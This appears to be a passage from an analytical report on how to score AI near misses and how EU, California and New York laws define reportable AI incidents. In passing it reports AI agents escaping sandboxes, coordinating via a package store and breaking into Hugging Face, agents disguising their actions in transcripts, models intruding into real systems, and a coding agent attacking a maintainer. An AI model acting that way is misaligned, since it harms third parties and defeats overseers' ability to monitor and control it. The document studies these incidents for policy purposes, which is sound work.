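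The method can assign a high risk to an event even when the emergency systems worked. In August 2020, high winds from a storm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the electricity grid for about 24 hours. According to NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, the emergency systems kept working and inspectors found no violations. NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) still put the probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000, close to the level of a significant precursor, because the emergency systems could have failed while the plant depended on them. A separate NRC presentation notes that the plant's extra emergency equipment, known as FLEX, had "significantly improved" the risk.

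The precursor score follows the chain of events only as far as core damage, which is itself a surrogate. The Level 3 study described earlier showed that most core damage would cause no early deaths, so the score does not indicate how many people an event might have killed.

### Scoring an AI near miss

The same reasoning works for the building firm in the invoice fraud example. At the rates used earlier, a fraudulent email's chances of getting past the spam filter, the clerk, the phone call and the bank are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the average theft is $50,000. The table shows scores for four emails that cost the firm nothing. Barriers that failed are given a failure probability of 1, and the others keep their usual chance of failing.

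| What stopped the fraud | Chance of theft | Potential loss |
|---|---|---|
| The spam filter | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.004 | $200 |
| The clerk's suspicion | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008 | $400 |
| The phone call | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | $4,000 |
| The bank | 0.8 | $40,000 |

The actual severity is zero every time, but the last email scores 200 times as high as the first. A firm with limited time should investigate the last one.

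The scores depend on figures that may be wrong. Suppose a clerk believed a fraudulent email and a phone call exposed the fraud. The score would depend on the reason for the call, which the record of the event would not show.

| How often staff would skip the call | Chance of theft | Potential loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $0 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.008 | $400 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.08 | $4,000 |
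| 9 times in 10 | 0.72 | $36,000 |

The last row could describe a firm where staff rarely phone suppliers, and the clerk called only because she had a question about a delivery. If the firm's managers investigate every near miss with a potential loss above $1,000, whether they investigate this one depends on this one estimate. An investigator should therefore ask both why this barrier worked and why the others failed.

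These scores also shouldn't be added up to estimate yearly risk. Among 100 emails, the near misses' scores would total about $50,000 on average, but the expected loss is only $20,000. The method counts a failure as certain once it has happened but gives no credit for a success, so it makes the firm look more vulnerable than it is.

A score for the Hugging Face intrusion would be much less reliable, because nobody has failure rates for sandboxes or figures for how often staff stop a test after an alert. Analysts would also have to estimate how likely the agents were to do something destructive with their access. One might say 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000, and their scores would differ by a factor of 100. For now, a list of which barriers failed, which held and why would be more useful than a single score.

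### Hindsight

An alert looks like an obvious warning once investigators know that a break-in followed. OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed or did not act on several of them. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts staff had handled and how many had been false alarms.

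Hindsight does not fully explain that decision, though. The staff who responded already knew that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Another team had seen agents reach the internet a month earlier. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the message board was. OpenAI seems to have had enough information to be worried, but the information was not all in one place.

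A good outcome can mislead investigators. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled much of its safety equipment, and workers prevented core damage with improvised repairs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that a single mistake could have used up the little time they had. In 1982, the NRC estimated that another fire that disabled as much equipment would have a 39% chance of leading to core damage.

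### Evidence that the developer holds

Outsiders who investigate an AI incident usually depend on the company whose system caused it. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's response. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it.

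The transcripts were also hard to use. There were more than a thousand, all extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, an agent had disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale.

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not check it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. If that is true, the incident is weaker evidence about the risk from those products.

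A developer can also overlook its own incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic had missed a batch of transcripts, which it found in August while preparing material for METR. That batch contained a fourth case, from January.

A family that sues can ask the court to order a company to hand over records. Outsiders could check Character Technologies' statement that the boy had rewritten some replies only with the company's logs, for example. But a settlement can end a case before the evidence becomes public. Hoefer also points out that a candid incident report can help a plaintiff show what a company knew and when. Companies therefore have a reason to write less candid reports, and METR admits that it kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies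 from inviting investigators.

### What one case cannot show

A single incident can prove that something is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens. In OpenAI's July tests, about 700 of tens of thousands of agents attacked Hugging Face, which is at most a few per cent. That figure is not a good estimate of the probability that an agent will attack someone, because the 700 agents shared information and gave each other tasks, which makes them closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. They were also working without the usual safeguards, and many had impossible tasks. The 20 visa applications can't be converted into a rate either, because nobody has published how many times Anthropic's models left a real form alone.

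The NRC's programme avoids this problem by combining many events. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme's main purpose is to assess the risk from all US plants together over a period. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024. Initial screening removed 141, and 9 of the remaining 24 were found to be precursors. Inspectors identified a tenth precursor that had no event report.

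Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A count of near misses would therefore be a poor surrogate for risk, and so would any single year's events. AI companies would probably need to score their near misses consistently for years before a regulator could see a trend.

A single incident can still help identify causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to determine whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. For example, if investigators suspect that impossible tasks taught a model to cheat, the developer could train one version with those tasks and one without, and compare how often each tries to leave its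 sandbox.

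## Severity thresholds in law and how they perform when tested

A full investigation of an AI incident can take months, but laws in the European Union, California and New York give companies between 24 hours and 15 days to report a serious one. Lawmakers had to decide whether companies should report only harm or also surrogates for it, such as the theft of a model.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

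The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain outcomes. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an unofficial online copy of the rules, lists four:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
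- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition sets no numerical limits. The third outcome is a surrogate because it requires only a breach of the law. If a hiring tool illegally screened out older applicants, for example, nobody would need to work out who would otherwise have got the job.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an official web page with the text as amended in July 2026, gives the deadlines. A provider normally has 15 days after it becomes aware of an incident, but 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is disrupted. The two-day deadline also applies to a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that has harmed or "is likely to harm" people in at least two other member states.

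A provider must report a harm if there is a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused it, and must report a death if it only suspects a causal link. In the earlier example of 14 suicides, four of which chatbots had caused, a provider that suspected a link in every case would have to report all 14. This makes sense for an early warning, but there would be 3.5 times as many reports as deaths caused by chatbots.

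A count of these reports would also miss many deaths. Article 73 requires providers of AI in medical devices, which have their own reporting rules, to report only breaches of fundamental rights. To measure how often medical AI kills patients, researchers would have to combine Article 73 reports with those made under the medical device rules.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for these rules. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 will therefore probably have little effect before those dates.

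Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, from the law firm Freshfields, explains that the Commission's draft guidance does not cover this duty. A voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers can comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it). Article 73 has no five-day deadline, so this one appears to come from the Code. It makes the theft reportable before anyone has used the stolen model to do harm.

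### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of models above the computing-power threshold described earlier. A surrogate therefore decides who must report, while harm mostly decides what they must report. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

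1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer's loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

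A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

Secondary sources can misrepresent these thresholds. Gomez and colleagues present 50 people and $1 billion as SB 53's reporting thresholds, but those figures don't apply to every trigger. If a developer loses control of a model, one injured person is enough to require a report. They also write that a theft of model weights counts if it damages property, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections. The reporting rule requires death or bodily injury.

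The statute's second trigger is ambiguous. If a model gives someone expert help to make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds of people but kills three, the deaths might count as harm from a catastrophic risk, or a lawyer could argue that the catastrophe never materialised. The correct reading depends on whether the threshold of 50 applies to potential or actual severity.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same four triggers, according to the amendment text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred, while California gives them 15 days from discovery.

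| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55 and the Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | Death or bodily injury from loss of control or from theft or misuse of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk | Same as California |
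| What counts without proven harm | Breach of fundamental rights law; widespread infringement that is likely to harm people | Breach of fundamental rights law; serious cybersecurity breach | Deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Same as California |
| Numerical limits | None | None | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in the definition of catastrophic risk | Same as California |
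| Causal link | Direct or indirect; reasonable likelihood is enough, or suspicion for a death | Direct or indirect; reasonable suspicion is enough for a death or infrastructure disruption | Theft or loss of control must cause the injury; the model must materially contribute to a catastrophe | Same as California |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
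| In effect from | December 2027 or August 2028, in practice | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main trigger | Harm, with a legal breach as a surrogate | Both harm and surrogates | Harm, with one surrogate | Harm, with one surrogate |

The next table applies the definitions to five invented events, assuming that the AI systems are within each law's scope.

| Event | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California or New York? |
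|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong answer about a dose puts a patient in hospital | Yes | No |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Under the Code only | No |
| A developer loses control of an agent, which breaks someone's arm | Yes, if the injury is serious | Yes |
| In ordinary use, a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | No | Yes, if it materially increases catastrophic risk |
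| An agent acting alone steals $150,000 from each of 10,000 firms | Probably | Only if the thefts are a single incident |

The hospital patient's injury does not count under either state's law because it did not involve stolen weights, a loss of control or a catastrophic risk. The thefts in the last row total $1.5 billion, which is over the threshold, but each firm's loss is far below it. Neither law has a rule for deciding whether thefts by the same agent are one incident or 10,000.

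Even when companies report, researchers will learn little about severity. The California reporting form must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to include the number of victims, the size of any loss or the amount of use. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The penalty for failing to report applies only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue.

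### Federal guidance as an alternative

The "control incident" trigger in the new US federal guidance, described earlier, doesn't depend on harm. The intrusion into Hugging Face would probably meet it. Under the two states' definitions, the intrusion could qualify only as deception, and a developer could argue that the agents' small-scale disguises did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

An earlier version of New York's bill was closer to the federal definition. It covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model acting autonomously without a user asking it to, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The amended law replaced this with the narrower deception trigger. Companies will have fewer minor events to report, but the state will receive fewer reports of near misses, which it could use to estimate how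 often safeguards fail.

Both states can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own reporting rules. The federal document must be intended to detect, assess or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard would violate state law if it failed to meet it, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on that developer. New York, unlike California, would also require a copy of each report.

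The definition of a control incident might not be an adequate substitute on its own, because it would cover an agent that escapes without hurting anyone but not a person who steals a model's weights and uses them to injure someone.

### Testing criteria on ten incidents

The criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested concern a related decision, whether an incident needs an international response. The researchers developed eight criteria from existing AI rules and from other fields such as finance and public health. An assessor takes an incident through them in order:

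1. Did AI help to cause it?
2. Is it outside the scope, as military uses may be?
3. Is it so dangerous that it needs an immediate response, even without confirmed harm?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
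7. Could irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The assessor then escalates the incident to an international response, issues an alert to share information or offer help, or discards the incident. Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents, asking which criterion would have triggered a response to each and what evidence would have been available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

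- They escalated five incidents: state-backed cyber espionage with Claude Code, sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, psychological harm from chatbots, a group of Russian influence campaigns, and a network of websites that planted disinformation for AI models to learn.
- They issued alerts for two: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
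- They discarded three: an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

Gomez and colleagues compared the wording of the EU and California laws with their own criteria but did not apply the laws to the ten incidents, so their claim that the laws would miss incidents rests on a reading of the texts. Nobody independently decided which of the incidents deserved a response, so the results do not give an error rate. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might reach different decisions.

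Two of the escalations also seem to conflict with the study's own rule. Unless an incident triggers an immediate response, escalation requires level 4 severity and spread across borders. On the written scale, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm exceeded level 3 in any single category. Gomez and colleagues escalated them after judging the combined harm more severe, but the scale has no method for combining categories. They reasonably treat this as a flaw in the scale, but another team using it could have decided against escalation.

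### Harms that the criteria handled badly

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role. Manipulation and psychological harm were harder to assess, partly because the severity scale's descriptions fit them poorly. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That estimate probably covers only psychosis and mania, because the OpenAI figure given earlier for suicidal planning or intent is about twice as high.

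The severity scale also makes no adjustment for vulnerable people. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion may do much more damage to someone who already has psychosis, but the incident would get the same severity level. Developers already try to identify children and users in mental distress, and Gomez and colleagues suggest using this information when rating severity. A company would need to decide how much to raise the rating, and its software might misidentify who is vulnerable.

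Gomez and Machado (2026) write in their research summary, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that "loss of control" has no agreed definition. SB 53 uses the phrase without defining it, so an agent that ignores one instruction and an agent that copies itself to another company's servers could both count. A developer who wanted to avoid filing a report would choose a narrower meaning.

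Some patterns are visible only across several companies. If ten developers each see a few attempts to get help with the same weapon, none may see enough to raise an alarm. Sharing data would help, but Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete data from every developer would not have revealed the Russian influence campaigns, which intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors found.

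A company's argument that its own model is safe can also leave "severe" undefined. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers found no definition of "severe harm" in it, so they supplied one: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. An accident that killed 60 people would fall below this range of deaths but exceed California's threshold for a catastrophe.

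### Setting measurable proxies in advance

A company may be unable to apply a legal definition before the deadline. To decide whether an AI system has breached fundamental rights law, it must find the relevant obligations, interpret them and look for evidence in its data. Gomez and Machado suggest that for thresholds like this "measurable proxies could be defined before incidents occur", which supports using surrogates when there is no time to trace the full chain.

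A regulator could, for example, require a report whenever a hiring tool selects women for interview at less than 80% of the rate for men. US regulators have long used a similar ratio as a warning sign of discrimination. The company could calculate it in minutes, while a court might take years to decide whether the tool was unlawful. The ratio would sometimes be misleading, because applicants may differ in their qualifications, and a company could improve it by interviewing women it did not intend to hire. It is therefore better suited to starting an investigation than to deciding how severe the discrimination was.

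Financial regulation already uses such measures. Gomez and colleagues cite the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, whose thresholds for technical failures include more than 100,000 affected clients, over 24 hours of disruption and costs above €100,000. A bank can find the first two figures in its own records before it knows how much its customers have lost. The rules also require banks to combine related failures with the same root cause, which would help with the 10,000 thefts above.

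Gomez and colleagues propose immediate escalation, without waiting for any measure of harm, if a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals its weights or its developer loses control of it. International health rules similarly require notification of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify immediate escalation by three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the eventual harm. The second condition depends on an estimate of how likely these events are to lead to harm. If most stolen models were never used to hurt anyone, theft alone would be weaker grounds for immediate escalation.

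For continuous harms, they recommend monitoring against a baseline, as described earlier, but regulators would first have to agree on categories of harm. The earlier example of a chain of ten pharmacies shows why the choice of measure matters. Each month, the chain's chatbot answers 50,000 questions about doses, about 200 of them wrongly, and these errors put an average of five patients in hospital. Suppose a regulator requires a report if admissions reach 11 in a month. If admissions vary at random around the average, a false alarm would occur about once every six years. But if the average doubled to 10, admissions would have only a 42% chance of reaching the threshold in any month. The increase would take an average of 2.4 months to detect, by which time about 12 extra patients would have gone to hospital.

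A limit of 250 wrong answers a month would almost never cause a false alarm. If the number of errors doubled, the chatbot would reach the limit in about 19 days, after roughly three extra admissions. The pharmacies would have to check the chatbot's answers to count the wrong ones, which is expensive. Checking only a sample would cost less but give a slower warning. The limit would also miss a rise in admissions caused by patients trusting the chatbot more, as in the earlier example of the more convincing version.
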